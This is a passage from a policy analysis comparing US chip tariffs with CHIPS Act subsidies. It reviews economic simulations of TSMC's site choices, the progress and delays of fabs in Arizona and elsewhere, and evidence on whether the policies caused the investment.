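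On the other hand, the model covers only chips imported on their own, and ITIF acknowledges that a tariff on products containing them would cost more. The model also leaves out any benefit from new American fabs. Both the model and Zhuo and Tiew's simulation suggest that chip buyers and the businesses that depend on them would bear much of the cost, but the model can't provide a reliable estimate of how large that cost would be.

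### Investment without public spending

The administration argues that access to American customers is valuable enough to persuade companies to build factories without subsidies. At TSMC's site in Arizona on 4 December, Trump said the tariffs reward companies that build in the United States and penalise those that don't, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump touts his tariffs at TSMC Arizona expansion*. Under this approach, taxpayers give companies nothing for building, and the government collects duties from those that refuse. The threat of tariffs can also work before anyone pays a higher price. Taiwanese companies promised $250 billion while nearly all of their chips were still entering duty-free.

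Trump also credited tariffs for TSMC's decision to build in Arizona. The Straits Times' *Trump touts TSMC investment in US chip plant to support AI boom* reports that the CHIPS Act had already supported the site with grants and loans, and that TSMC's total American commitment was $265 billion, not the $365 billion Trump announced. TSMC can claim the investment tax credit on fabs it starts building before the deadline. Tariffs may have led TSMC to build more, but they have not replaced public spending.

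A tariff threat also has to be believable to work. In February 2025 Trump suggested a chip tariff of 25% or more. Lutnick later threatened Taiwan with 100%, and Trump has now mentioned 300%. In practice, the administration has taxed two models of chip and exempted most of their uses. The larger numbers matter little to Taiwan as long as the deal's 15% ceiling holds. Chipmakers know that carrying out the threat would hurt American AI companies too.

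Companies with large American sales may still take the threat of tariffs seriously. In the quota example, building in the United States cost $6.4 billion more than building abroad but avoided about $20 billion in duties. The expected savings would therefore exceed the extra cost if the company saw roughly a one-in-three chance that a 15% tariff would cover all its American sales for the fab's first ten years. If the tariff covered only chips imported on their own, and not those inside other products, the savings would be smaller than the extra cost even if the tariff were certain.

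Most of those ten years would fall under other presidents. Trump's term ends in January 2029, and ITIF estimates that a fab on a new American site can take more than five years to build. A later president could lower the tariff by proclamation, without a vote in Congress.

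## Economic models that compare tariffs with subsidies

No broad chip tariff has yet come into force, so economists have to simulate how one would compare with a subsidy. In 2025 Zhuo and Tiew modeled both to estimate whether TSMC would have earned more by building one of its Taiwanese fabs in the United States instead. They concluded that a tariff would have made the American site more profitable, but that subsidies like those in the CHIPS Act would not. Their conclusion about subsidies depends on what looks like a mistake in valuing the tax credit, and their conclusion about tariffs depends heavily on which customers count as American.

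### TSMC's Fab 14, moved on paper

Zhuo and Tiew studied TSMC's Fab 14 in Taiwan because their data end in 2015, too early to cover the company's decision to build in Arizona, which they would have preferred to study. TSMC began building Fab 14 in 2000 and opened it in 2004 with its best process at the time, 130 nanometres. It upgraded the fab until it reached 40 nanometres in 2008, then stopped. By 2015 the company had spent $6.6 billion on the fab, about a tenth of the $65 billion it had planned for its first three Arizona fabs by 2024.

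The data cover both 11,927 orders that chip designers placed with foundries and fabs around the world. The record of each order includes the price, quantity, process and fab region, but not who bought or made the wafers. The economists therefore had to estimate each foundry's costs by searching for the costs that would make simulated prices, sales and profit margins match the real ones.

Every order in the model is an auction in which a chip designer takes bids from all the foundries that offer the right process and picks the cheapest. The winner can charge about what the second-cheapest foundry would have needed to cover its costs, so its profit is about the gap between their costs. A foundry's cost depends on the process, the company, its capacity, the fab's location and some luck. TSMC's efficiency lowers its cost by 14% of a common benchmark, and a Taiwanese location lowers it by another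 9.4% compared with North America. A foundry also saves 8% when it serves a customer in its own region.

Suppose the benchmark cost is $1,000 a wafer. Leaving out size and luck, TSMC's cost is then $766 in Taiwan and $861 in the United States, but its U.S. cost falls to $781 if the customer is American. If the runner-up is UMC, another Taiwanese foundry, with a cost of $935, TSMC charges $935. On an American customer's order, TSMC earns $169 a wafer if it produces in Taiwan and $154 if it produces in the United States, a difference of only $15. On a Chinese customer's order, it earns $169 in Taiwan and $74 in the United States, a difference of $95.

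This is why the American site does worse as it ages. Until about 2010, few foundries could match Fab 14, and most customers for its newest processes were American. Later, more rivals offered 40-nanometre chips and more of the customers were in Asia, so an American Fab 14 would have lost orders or filled them at thin margins. The simulated loss is small in the early years and totals $1.8 billion by 2015.

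| Policies in force | TSMC's profit, Fab 14 in Taiwan | TSMC's profit, Fab 14 in the US | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $74.0 billion | $72.1 billion | −$1.8 billion |
| US export controls | $67.8 billion | $66.3 billion | −$1.6 billion |
| Chinese tax breaks | $70.6 billion | $68.8 billion | −$1.8 billion |
| Both | $65.0 billion | $63.4 billion | −$1.6 billion |
| Both, plus a US tariff | $65.0 billion | $70.9 billion | +$5.9 billion |

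The profits are for the whole company from 2004 to 2015, and rounding accounts for the small mismatches. The simulated total of $74.0 billion is close to TSMC's actual $77.1 billion. Zhuo and Tiew modeled export controls as a ban on TSMC selling Chinese customers anything within four generations of its best process. They modeled the tax breaks as a cut in the costs of fabs in China equal to 5% of the benchmark. Both policies hurt TSMC badly wherever Fab 14 is located, so they hardly affect the choice of site.

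### What the subsidies are worth

The American site also costs more to build. Zhuo and Tiew trained a neural network on 1,185 past fab projects and used it to estimate the investment at $7.8 billion in the United States, about $1.2 billion more than in Taiwan. Adding the lost profit brings the disadvantage to about $3.0 billion. They subtract $1.3 billion in subsidies from this, consisting of a grant worth 10% of the investment, the same share TSMC received in Arizona, and a 25% tax credit that they value at only $0.5 billion.

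A quarter of $7.8 billion is $1.95 billion. According to the notes to their results, Zhuo and Tiew applied a federal tax rate of 21% and a state rate of 5%, and $7.8 billion × 0.25 × 0.26 is about $0.5 billion. That calculation values the subsidy as a tax deduction, which saves a company only its tax rate on each dollar. A credit reduces the tax bill dollar for dollar, and with direct pay a company can collect all of it in cash. The last two columns below show the subsidy recalculated as a credit and are not Zhuo and Tiew's results.

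| | As published, 25% credit | 25% credit in full | 35% credit in full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | $0.78 billion | $0.78 billion | $0.78 billion |
| Tax credit | $0.51 billion | $1.95 billion | $2.73 billion |
| Total support | $1.29 billion | $2.73 billion | $3.51 billion |
| Disadvantage of the US site | $3.0 billion | $3.0 billion | $3.0 billion |
| Support minus disadvantage | −$1.7 billion | −$0.3 billion | +$0.5 billion |

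If the credit is counted in full, the original CHIPS Act subsidies nearly close the gap, and today's 35% credit more than closes it. A company that takes the credit loses some depreciation deductions, but tax also reduces the cost of the extra investment and the lost profit by about the same proportion, so the comparison barely changes. The size of the grant matters more. TSMC's grant is now only about 2.5% of the $265 billion it has promised to invest in the United States. At that rate, the grant and the 35% credit would total $2.9 billion, which almost exactly equals the gap.

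These totals are too imprecise to settle whether the subsidy is adequate. Zhuo and Tiew give a range of $0.6 billion to $1.8 billion for the extra investment and $1.1 billion to $2.5 billion for the lost profit, and the profit ranges exclude error from the choice of orders in the sample. The totals also combine sums from different years without discounting, which makes subsidies look weaker because the money arrives early and the losses come late. If the lost profit came an average of seven years after the investment, discounting it at the 8% rate used earlier would reduce it from $1.8 billion to $1.05 billion. The total disadvantage would then be $2.25 billion, less than the 25% credit and the grant together. However, the simulation stops in 2015, when yearly losses were still large, and the real Fab 14 did not close that year.

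The $3.0 billion may also include some capital costs twice. Zhuo and Tiew fitted the model to foundries' gross margins, which normally already deduct depreciation of factory equipment.

### Why the tariff does so well

In the $1,000 example, suppose the United States puts a tariff of $100 on each imported wafer. If TSMC produces in Taiwan, UMC faces the same tariff, so TSMC still wins the order, receives $935 and earns $169. The American customer pays the extra $100. If TSMC produces in the United States, it can raise its price to $1,035 before UMC becomes cheaper, and at that price it earns $254.

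Zhuo and Tiew set the tariff at 10% of the benchmark cost, which they consider conservative because officials were then discussing 25% or more. The tariff leaves TSMC's profit from the Taiwanese site unchanged at $65.0 billion and raises profit from the American site by $7.5 billion. Nearly all of the American site's advantage comes in the later years, when the fab sells mature chips to American customers who would otherwise have bought from cheaper foundries in Asia. Zhuo and Tiew don't fully explain why orders for the newest chips add so little. One possible reason is that Intel, which was competitive at the frontier in those years and also had American fabs, limited how far TSMC could raise its prices.

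A 10% tariff looks far larger than necessary to make TSMC choose the American site. With export controls and Chinese tax breaks in force, that site's disadvantage is $2.8 billion, including the extra investment. If the tariff's effect grew in proportion to its rate, a tariff of less than 4% would have been enough (10% × 2.8 ÷ 7.5). A $2.8 billion subsidy would have had the same effect on TSMC's choice without raising chip prices.

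Zhuo and Tiew warn that buyers' losses could be significant, but their model cannot show them because it assumes that every customer buys the same number of chips whatever the price. That assumption was reasonable between 2004 and 2015, when chips made up only 21% to 26% of the value of electronic products. They note that demand could respond more to price where chips are a larger share of the product's value, as in clusters of AI processors.

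The simulation also makes the tariff look more effective than it would be, because only Fab 14 moves. Foundries in North America filled 6% of the orders in the data, so an American Fab 14 would have had little competition in the protected market. If Samsung and UMC had built there as well, they would have competed for the same customers and pushed prices back towards American costs. The tariff would still have favoured American sites over foreign ones, but each fab would have gained much less from it.

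The model's most serious problem is that it treats an order from an American chip designer as an import into the United States. Nvidia is American, but many of the wafers it orders from TSMC end up in servers that never enter the country. Miao (2024), in *Technology Rivalry and Resilience Under Trade Disruptions*, found that North American companies provided about half of foundries' revenue, but estimated from sales of phones, tablets and PCs that the United States was only about a quarter of the final market. A tariff would therefore reach about half of the orders that Zhuo and Tiew apply it to. If the tariff's $7.5 billion effect fell in proportion, to $3.75 billion, it would still exceed the $2.8 billion disadvantage.

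However, most chips enter the country inside other products. ITIF's import figures imply that only about 30% of the chips Americans use are imported as separate chips. A tariff on those alone would be worth roughly $1.1 billion to the American site, and TSMC would do better to stay in Taiwan. In this model, the case for the tariff therefore depends on taxing the chips inside phones, servers and cars, which is much harder to administer.

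### A subsidy as insurance against lost trade

Zhuo and Tiew study what TSMC would gain from each policy, while Miao, then a doctoral student at Duke University, studies how a subsidy would benefit American chip buyers and does not consider tariffs. Miao's best-known result is that the CHIPS Act's 25% credit rate is ideal if the risk of a trade disruption is 35%.

Each period of the model has the same steps:

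1. One foundry, picked at random, can spend money on research to reach the next generation of chips. It may fail, and it cannot skip a generation.
2. Every foundry decides how much capacity to build in the United States, in China and in the rest of the world.
3. Trade either continues or stops. If it continues, foundries can ship chips anywhere. If it stops, each market has only the chips its own fabs make.

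A foundry adds capacity in a location until the expected revenue from one more wafer equals its cost after the subsidy:

(1 − ψ) × M_world + ψ × M_local = K × (1 − s)

Here ψ is the risk of disruption, M is the revenue from an extra wafer in the world market or the local one, K is the cost of the capacity and s is the subsidy rate. A higher subsidy leads to more capacity. American taxpayers pay for the whole subsidy, but while trade is open, the extra chips lower prices everywhere and Americans buy only about a quarter of them. If trade stops, Americans get them all. On average, they would get 25% of the extra chips with no risk of disruption, 40% with a 20% risk (0.8 × 25% + 20%) and 51% with a 35% risk. The best subsidy therefore rises with the risk.

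| Risk of disruption | Assumptions | Best US subsidy | Gain to US buyers after its cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Two foundries, no new technology | 9.4% | 1.0% |
| 20% | One foundry, no new technology | 19.7% | 4.3% |
| 20% | Competing foundries can develop new technology | 16.7% | 3.5% |
| 35% | Competing foundries can develop new technology | 25% | 6% |

A single foundry needs a larger subsidy than competing foundries would, because it limits capacity to keep its prices high. TSMC's dominance makes the single-foundry case relevant, though Miao's main result assumes competing foundries.

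A 35% risk is high because the model applies it every quarter, so trade would stop in about one quarter in three. The chance of at least one stoppage in a year would be 82% (1 − 0.65⁴). By comparison, a two-year blockade of Taiwan with a 3% chance of starting each year would interrupt trade about 6% of the time. Americans could still buy from South Korea during such a blockade, whereas in Miao's disruptions they lose access to every foreign fab at once.

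The case for a large subsidy is stronger if trade might stop for good. Miao finds that a small risk of permanent separation has about the same effect as a larger risk of temporary stoppages. But nobody knows either risk. The study's 20% baseline comes from an index of geopolitical tension and its past relationship with economic disasters in general, which is a loose guide to the chance of losing Taiwan's chips. The result is most useful for working out what supporters of a given subsidy must believe. Supporters of today's 35% credit must expect even more disruption than the 25% credit implied, or value something the model leaves out, such as military supply.

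Miao also estimates that, at a 20% risk, a 25% American subsidy raises the welfare of chip buyers in other countries by 4.6%, with 70% of that gain coming from faster progress to new generations of chips. This is more direct evidence than the 2013 work that Sastry and colleagues cite for their view that public money for chipmaking speeds up AI. However, the result depends on an imprecise estimate of how much less followers pay for research because they learn from the leader. In the model, they pay 22% as much as the leader for the same research effort, but the data are consistent with anything from 7% to 92%.

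### When guardrails help a Chinese foundry

Limits on building in China are meant to keep Chinese companies behind. Miao simulates a strict version, in which TSMC and Samsung cannot build capacity in China and China's SMIC learns less from them. SMIC then has to spend more to reach each new generation, but if trade stops, it has the whole Chinese market to itself, which makes each new generation worth more to it.

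SMIC's research effort depends on the ratio between the two:

Effort = √(β × G ÷ c) − 1

G is what SMIC gains from reaching the next generation, c is the unit cost of research and β discounts the future by one quarter. SMIC does no research when the formula gives a negative number. At a 20% risk of disruption, keeping TSMC and Samsung out raises SMIC's gain from moving from 7 to 5 nanometres by 113%. The guardrails therefore reduce SMIC's research effort only if they make research more than 2.13 times as expensive. If trade has stopped permanently, the guardrails have to triple SMIC's research costs to halt its progress.

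The guardrails do not always backfire. At a 20% risk, SMIC makes little progress even if the guardrails leave its research costs unchanged, because TSMC and Samsung can still export to China most of the time. The higher risks are more realistic for the newest chips, since American export controls already keep many of them out of China. But because of those controls, the CHIPS Act guardrails add less protection for SMIC than they do in the simulation. The real guardrails are also looser, since they let foreign companies keep their existing plants in China.

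### Learning that crosses borders

Governments often defend both tariffs and subsidies by arguing that a new industry needs time to learn. In Zhuo and Tiew's model, costs fall with time regardless of how much a fab has made, so neither tool can lower an American fab's costs by giving it more experience. The model therefore omits the effect that Goldberg and colleagues estimate, a fall of about 22% in unit cost with each doubling of past output (a figure unrelated to Miao's 22%).

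At that rate, a foundry with *x* times a rival's past output has *x*^−0.36 times the rival's unit cost. A subsidy that leads it to make 50% more wafers thus lowers its unit cost by about 14%, on top of what the subsidy pays for directly. An American fab would need to have made about a third more wafers than its Taiwanese competitor to overcome a 10% cost disadvantage through experience alone. Experience with one process also lowers the cost of other processes at the same foundry, so making mature chips may help a foundry a little with more advanced ones.

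Because some of this learning crosses borders, an American fab does not have to build up all of TSMC's experience itself under tariff protection. If it pulls ahead, some of its knowledge will flow to Taiwan. Goldberg and colleagues could not measure how much shared customers, equipment suppliers and other channels each contribute to these spillovers.

Goldberg (2024) argues in a Project Syndicate commentary that the United States has a strong chance of catching up with Taiwan because the two cooperate closely, and that American efforts to slow China's progress are likely to succeed. The prediction about China fits Miao's model only if losing access to foreign knowledge hurts Chinese foundries more than a protected home market helps them. The prediction about the United States depends on how much TSMC and Taiwan's government are willing to share, and Taiwan's policy is to keep its companies'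 newest processes at home.

Bown and Wang mention that some policymakers may hope for an even larger benefit, a cluster of companies like the one that grew up around early chipmaking in Silicon Valley, but none of these models includes that benefit.

### Whether China's support is exceptional

Goldberg and colleagues also find that China's support for chipmakers is substantial but not exceptional once they allow for the size of its market. To measure this support, they used software to identify subsidies and other chip policies in a worldwide database covering 2010 to 2022. They also worked out what each product cost to make and looked for countries where costs were lower than technology, experience and other measured factors could explain. They treated the unexplained part of the difference as a subsidy.

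Both methods can mismeasure subsidies. The database omits most of the Chinese government's financial support, much of which comes from provinces and cities. The second method could mistake any unmeasured advantage, such as better managers or suppliers, for a subsidy. Miao may make the opposite error by attributing TSMC's large market share to efficiency, but acknowledges that it could reflect past subsidies.

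Even if the finding is right, it only partly reassures China's competitors. If two countries subsidise chips at the same rate and one has a market four times as large, the larger one may add four times as much capacity. Foreign chipmakers have to compete with all of that capacity, whether or not the subsidy rate was normal.

### What spillovers mean for a subsidy race

When several governments subsidise the same industry, each may spend money only to cancel out the others. Goldberg and colleagues plan to simulate such a race but have not yet done so. Their estimates still show what the outcome depends on. Take two countries that can each spend $10 billion on chip subsidies:

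| | Rivals that share little knowledge | Partners that share a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit at home from the $10 billion | $12 billion | $8 billion |
| Effect on the other country | −$8 billion | +$6 billion |
| Net result if one country subsidises | +$2 billion for it, −$8 billion for the other | −$2 billion for it, +$6 billion for the other |
| Net result if both subsidise | −$6 billion each | +$4 billion each |

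The amounts are invented. Each of the two rivals gains $2 billion by subsidising, whatever the other does, so both subsidise and end up worse off than if neither had. The partners, by contrast, would each lose $2 billion by subsidising, so neither does, although both would gain if they agreed to subsidise together.

The United States and Taiwan are probably closer to the second case, while the United States and China are closer to the first and moving further into it. Goldberg and colleagues stress that knowledge crosses borders because companies choose to share it, and that they can also withhold it. Export controls and guardrails push companies to withhold it from China. If those measures work, Chinese subsidies will help American chipmakers less and take more business from them, and American subsidies will have the same effect on Chinese chipmakers. Goldberg's lecture slides, *Industrial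 Policy, International Spillovers, & Semiconductors*, offer the working hypothesis that industrial policy may not succeed at all without such spillovers.

Miao's model gives another reason to expect a subsidy race. When other countries offer larger subsidies, fewer fabs locate in the United States, and each one it attracts does more to protect American buyers, so the best American subsidy rises too. Miao expects that such a race could benefit only the chipmakers, and that governments would gain much more by coordinating. Allies would probably gain more from agreeing on who subsidises which part of the supply chain than from raising a tax credit by another few percentage points.

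### Leading-edge AI chips

The Fab 14 simulations describe an older and more competitive industry than the one that makes AI processors. Between 2004 and 2015, TSMC faced capable rivals for every process, so its price depended on their costs. It now has almost no rival for many leading-edge chips. In Zhuo and Tiew's model, a lone bidder charges the most the customer is willing to pay, although they never needed to apply this rule.

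Under that rule a tariff would fall on TSMC. If a customer would pay at most $3,000 for a wafer and the tariff is $100, TSMC can charge only $2,900 for one made in Taiwan. It could charge the full $3,000 for one made in an American fab, which would cost about $15 more to make in the earlier example. TSMC would therefore be $85 a wafer better off moving, as it was with UMC as the runner-up, but here the incentive is a penalty for staying in Taiwan. In practice TSMC may charge less than the most its customers would pay, and it could then pass some or all of the tariff on to them. How much AI developers would pay under a tariff therefore depends on TSMC's pricing, which neither model can measure.

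Location also affects TSMC's costs less for leading-edge wafers than for older ones. According to industry estimates that Miao cites, equipment accounts for 88% of the cost of a 5-nanometre wafer and labour for 2%, compared with 79% and 6% at 130 nanometres. Estimates based on Fab 14 therefore probably overstate the running-cost disadvantage of an American fab for AI chips. A tax credit suits such a fab well because it covers part of the equipment cost. The evidence for a tariff is strongest for mature chips, where an American fab faces many cheaper competitors. If TSMC keeps upgrading its Arizona fabs, they may never reach the stage at which the simulated tariff helped most.

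Scarce fab capacity weakens the comparison further. Foundries in Zhuo and Tiew's model can accept more orders than their fabs can fill, and customers make no long-term commitments. TSMC's founder, Morris Chang, said of the old arrangement, "It's our money, and it's only their words." While leading-edge fabs are nearly full, TSMC can sell whatever Arizona makes, so it loses few orders by manufacturing there. A slump could quickly change that and expose the Arizona fab to the competition that hurt the American Fab 14.

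Miao's data run to 2023, but the study estimates demand from sales of PCs, phones and tablets and does not count AI data centres separately. The United States probably buys more than a quarter of AI processors, in which case less of the benefit of an American subsidy goes abroad and the best subsidy rate is higher. The study leaves Intel out of its main results because Intel was not yet an important foundry.

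All of these simulations and cost estimates cover only the wafers that foundries process, leaving out high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging. In Miao's model, American buyers are therefore safe in a disruption if they have enough domestic wafer capacity, even if the memory for their AI processors comes from abroad.

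## What has been built in the United States, and how much of it the policies caused

TSMC and Intel now make advanced chips in volume in Arizona. According to Schmidt, the United States made no leading-edge chips before the CHIPS Act. Many of the other factories that politicians count as successes are still under construction, and some of the largest have only been pledged.

Companies have spent far less than they have announced. Deng and Heng's *Innovation Lightbulb* reports more than $540 billion of announced American chip investment since the CHIPS Act became law, and by November 2026 the figure had passed $825 billion. The Section 48D credit is a better guide to spending, because companies earn it on buildings and machines they have paid for. The Cato Institute found $14.7 billion in credits in company filings, which implies $42 billion to $59 billion of qualifying investment, depending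 on how much of it earned 35% and how much 25%. That total excludes TSMC, Samsung, Micron and SK hynix, so actual spending is much higher, but probably still well short of $825 billion.

### TSMC's fabs in Arizona

| Fab | Process | State in December 2026 | Volume production |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4-nanometre | Operating | Since late 2024 |
| Second | 3-nanometre | Building finished, machines going in | Due July–September 2027 |
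| Third | 2-nanometre and A16, a more advanced process | Under construction since spring 2025 | Due by the end of the decade |
| Fourth | – | Under construction since March 2026 | No date |
| Fifth | – | Ground broken on 4 December 2026 | No date |

The processes and production dates come from Trading Center's *TSMC apre il cantiere della quinta fabbrica in Arizona* (2026), and the construction dates from Evertiq's *TSMC breaks ground on third Arizona fab* (2025) and Mint's *‘No more wafers’*. The first fab's 4-nanometre process is advanced enough for Nvidia's Blackwell AI processors but two generations behind the 2-nanometre process TSMC has run in volume in Taiwan since late 2025. The second fab will still be a generation behind, and Arizona will not make 2-nanometre chips for TSMC's customers until the third fab opens.

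Apple expects the site to make more than 100 million chips for its products in 2026, and AMD says it has shipped millions of server processors made there, Mint reports. Trading Center points out that the two figures cover different products and periods, so they can't be added together. They also give little information about AI chip production. If a wafer held 500 usable phone chips or 60 AI processors, Apple's 100 million chips would take 200,000 wafers, enough to make 12 million AI processors instead.

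TSMC's Arizona site made a profit of about $514 million in 2025, its first full year of mass production, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Arizona project proceeds well but faces water, labor challenges* (2026). *Chips in the Desert* (Bue, 2026) puts the site's losses over the previous four years at NT$39.4 billion, of which the 2025 profit recovers about two-fifths. Grants and tax credits probably lower the fab's recorded costs, so the profit doesn't show that the site would pay for itself without them.

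TSMC's first two Arizona fabs have both run late. In July 2023 TSMC postponed the first from 2024 to 2025, blaming a shortage of workers who could install chipmaking equipment, according to the Congressional Research Service. Arizona's construction unions disputed this, saying local workers had built Intel's fabs for decades without comparable delays. They accused TSMC of looking for an excuse to bring in cheaper foreign workers. The two sides reached an agreement that December, and the fab opened in late 2024 after all. TSMC first promised the second fab for 2026, then postponed it by at least a year, and has since brought the date forward a little because of customer demand.

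TSMC's full $265 billion plan is for ten fabs, two advanced packaging plants and a research centre. AP's *Trump highlights jobs tied to AI boom in Arizona* calls the sum aspirational because TSMC says it has no timeline for reaching it. TSMC's capital spending worldwide totalled $167 billion in the five years to 2025, according to its *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). If TSMC kept spending at its 2026 budget of about $62 billion a year and put a third of that into Arizona, it would take about 13 years to spend $265 billion there.

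### Intel, Samsung, Micron and SK hynix

Intel's Arizona chips are more advanced than the ones TSMC makes there. Intel put its 18A process, a rival to TSMC's 2-nanometre one, into mass production in Arizona in autumn 2025, according to SemiWiki's *World's top chipmaker plans to secure land in Arizona beyond $165bn investment*. But Intel still makes chips mainly for itself, so AI developers who want Nvidia's or Google's chips depend on TSMC.

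Samsung announced its fab in Taylor, Texas, in November 2021 and planned to start production in 2024. In December 2023 it postponed full-scale production to 2025. The Congressional Research Service reports that industry media suggested slow CHIPS Act funding had contributed to the delay. Samsung also needs outside customers to fill the plant, but its low yields make them hard to attract.

Micron's delay is longer, and it matters more for AI because the company makes high-bandwidth memory. In November 2025 Micron postponed the opening of the first of its planned fabs in New York state from 2028 to the third quarter of 2030, even though it has a grant of more than $6 billion and could claim a 35% credit. The Congressional Research Service lists this among the delays linked to a shortage of workers who can build and equip fabs.

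SK hynix's plant in Indiana, which will package high-bandwidth memory, has not opened yet. When it does, the United States will still depend on South Korea for the memory chips themselves.

### What still happens abroad

TSMC does all of its advanced packaging in Asia, so AI processors made in Arizona have to leave the country before anyone can use them. TSMC sends the finished wafers to Taiwan, where it joins the processors to memory that comes mostly from South Korea. In January 2026 TSMC was still applying for permits to build its first American packaging plant. Until that plant or a competitor's can package the processors, the Arizona fabs would be little help to AI developers during a blockade of Taiwan.

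Packaging is also a bottleneck. C.C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, told analysts in July that packaging capacity was so tight that it limited customers' growth, and that TSMC would welcome competing packaging technology. Intel sells such technology, so a customer could in principle have TSMC make a processor in Arizona and Intel package it. That would do more for American self-sufficiency in AI chips than another TSMC fab without packaging.

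### Forecasts of the American share

Officials have made different promises about how many chips the United States will produce, partly because they count different things. Gina Raimondo, Commerce Secretary under President Biden, said the CHIPS Act put the country on course to make about 20% of the world's most advanced logic chips by 2030, according to Bue. Her successor, Howard Lutnick, said in December 2026 that less than 2% of the cutting-edge chips Americans use had been made in the United States, and that new fabs would raise this to 40% and then 50%.

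Lutnick's target is half of American demand, while Raimondo's is 20% of world output. If the United States uses a quarter of the world's advanced chips, as it does of chips in general, meeting half its demand would take 12.5% of world output, well below Raimondo's target. If AI has raised the American share of demand to half, Lutnick's target becomes 25% of world output and is more ambitious than Raimondo's.

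Either target will be hard to reach by 2030. Only one more TSMC fab in Arizona has a firm opening date. The third is due at the end of the decade, and its processes will no longer be the newest by then, because TSMC plans to start volume production of its next generation, A14, in 2028. Meanwhile, TSMC is building 13 leading-edge and packaging plants in Taiwan over the next several years, one more than it plans for Arizona in total. Jacobs' projection that the United States will still make about 10% of all the world's chips in 2030 looks more realistic than either official's forecast, though it also covers mature chips.

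### From $12 billion to $265 billion

TSMC has raised its American commitment four times since 2020, under three quite different sets of policies.

| Date | Total pledged | Subsidies at the time | Tariffs and other pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | $12 billion | State and city help, no federal chip programme | US officials lobbied TSMC to build |
| December 2022 | $40 billion | CHIPS Act four months old, 25% credit | None on Taiwanese chips |
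| 2024 | $65 billion | Grant and loan agreed | None on Taiwanese chips |
| March 2025 | $165 billion | 25% credit, Trump hostile to grants | Threat of chip tariffs up to 100% |
| July 2026 | $265 billion | 35% credit, closing to new projects in December | Taiwan deal tied tariff relief to investment |

TSMC announced its original $12 billion investment more than two years before the CHIPS Act passed, but government helped secure it. Arizona's development agency first pitched the state to TSMC in 2013, and Phoenix committed $200 million for infrastructure. Keith Krach, then a senior State Department official, lobbied the company, according to Harvard's Belfer Center. Krach also worked with Senators John Cornyn and Mark Warner on the first CHIPS bill, which they introduced a month after TSMC's announcement, so TSMC may well have expected federal money from the start.

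The investment increases of 2022 and 2024 are the best evidence that subsidies led to more building. They added $53 billion when grants and tax credits were available and nobody was threatening a chip tariff. The CHIPS office has also described bargaining specifically for the second and third fabs.

TSMC's $100 billion pledge of March 2025 is the best evidence that tariffs brought investment. Lutnick said at the White House that TSMC was investing to "avoid the tariffs". Peng (2025), in *Semiconductor Tariffs as Policy Whiplash*, doubts that tariffs were the deciding factor. Nearly all of TSMC's major customers are American, and they wanted a supply outside Taiwan. TSMC also had other reasons to please the administration with a large pledge. Trump was calling Taiwan's position in chips a monopoly, which raised the prospect of an antitrust case, and officials were pressing TSMC to partner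 with Intel.

By July 2026, orders had become an even stronger motive. TSMC expected its revenue to grow by more than 40% that year, and Wei said demand would probably stay very strong until 2029 or 2030. When asked for a schedule, he said it would depend on the market and customers.

### Why the dates cannot settle it

In July 2026 TSMC had more orders than it could fill, faced a threatened tariff, and could claim a 35% credit if it started building by the end of the year. We cannot tell from its announcement which of these mattered most. Companies also respond to policies they expect, so a law can cause a project that begins before the law is passed.

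The size of the pledges is a little more informative than their dates. TSMC's commitment was 2.2 times its worldwide capital spending for the year in 2024, four times in 2025 and about 4.3 times in 2026. The March 2025 increase was therefore large relative to the company's spending, while the July 2026 increase did little more than keep pace with the company's growth. This fits the view that political pressure mattered in 2025 and that demand explains most of the later rise, but the evidence is weak because a pledge without a deadline commits TSMC to very little.

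Demand for AI chips explains how much TSMC builds better than it explains where. A shortage gives TSMC a reason to add fabs, but it can still build them more cheaply in Taiwan, so something else has to favour Arizona, whether money, fear of tariffs or customers who will pay for a second location. Money alone is apparently not enough, since, according to Peng, TSMC turned down generous offers from Qatar and other Middle Eastern countries, where it has no major customers.

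TSMC says its overseas decisions depend on customers' needs and "a necessary level of government support". If it needs both, removing either would stop the project, so we can't sensibly divide the credit between subsidies and customers by percentage. But TSMC has an interest in describing support as necessary. The Korea Times' *Trump to break ground on TSMC's Arizona expansion in US chipmaking push* (2026) reports that the company has told Texas officials its decision on a $22.6 billion fab in Brazos County will depend partly on property tax relief. Without that relief, TSMC might build elsewhere in the United States, in which case the tax break would only change the fab's location within the country.

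Policies can also change when a company builds. TSMC broke ground on its fifth Arizona fab less than four weeks before the 31 December deadline to start construction under the Section 48D tax credit. Pouring foundations by then would satisfy the IRS, though a groundbreaking ceremony alone would not. The credit may therefore explain why TSMC started in December, even if it would have built the same fab in 2028 without it.

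### Projects older than the law

Cato's case that companies would have built anyway rests mainly on projects that were public before the CHIPS Act. Jack Salmon found that, of the grant dollars he could match to project announcements, 65% went to projects announced before the president signed the law, and 27% to projects announced before the bill was introduced. Scott Lincicome reviewed the investments that the White House credited to the Act. In 2024 testimony to Congress, published by the Cato Institute, he said many had been announced months or years too early for the Act to have caused them.

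The gap between Salmon's two figures represents the 38% of matched money that went to projects announced while Congress was considering a subsidy. The announcement dates don't show whether the companies were counting on one. If every project announced before the law would have gone ahead regardless, at most 35% of the matched dollars went to additional projects. If only the projects announced before the bill would have gone ahead regardless, the limit is 73%. If the tax credit follows the same pattern, it would cost taxpayers at least $1.00 per extra dollar of investment in the first case and at least 48 cents in the second.

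These limits leave out changes in scale. A company can announce a project before a law and enlarge it afterwards, as TSMC did when it expanded its plan from one fab for $12 billion to three for $65 billion. Counting all of such a project as predating the law would understate what the subsidy achieved.

Spending on factory construction also began rising before any company could claim the credit. In early 2021 companies were spending about $7 billion a year to build computer, electronic and electrical factories. By the time the CHIPS Act became law in August 2022, the yearly rate had reached $45 billion, according to the Cato Institute. These Census Bureau figures include battery plants, so they overstate the growth in chip factory construction.

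### Building in expectation of a subsidy

Supporters of the Act reply that companies anticipated it. In June 2021 the Senate passed an earlier version with $52 billion for chips by 68 votes to 32, and from then on many observers assumed there would be some kind of subsidy. *Employment Impacts of the CHIPS Act* (Erten, Stiglitz and Verhoogen, 2025) provides the best evidence that companies acted on this expectation.

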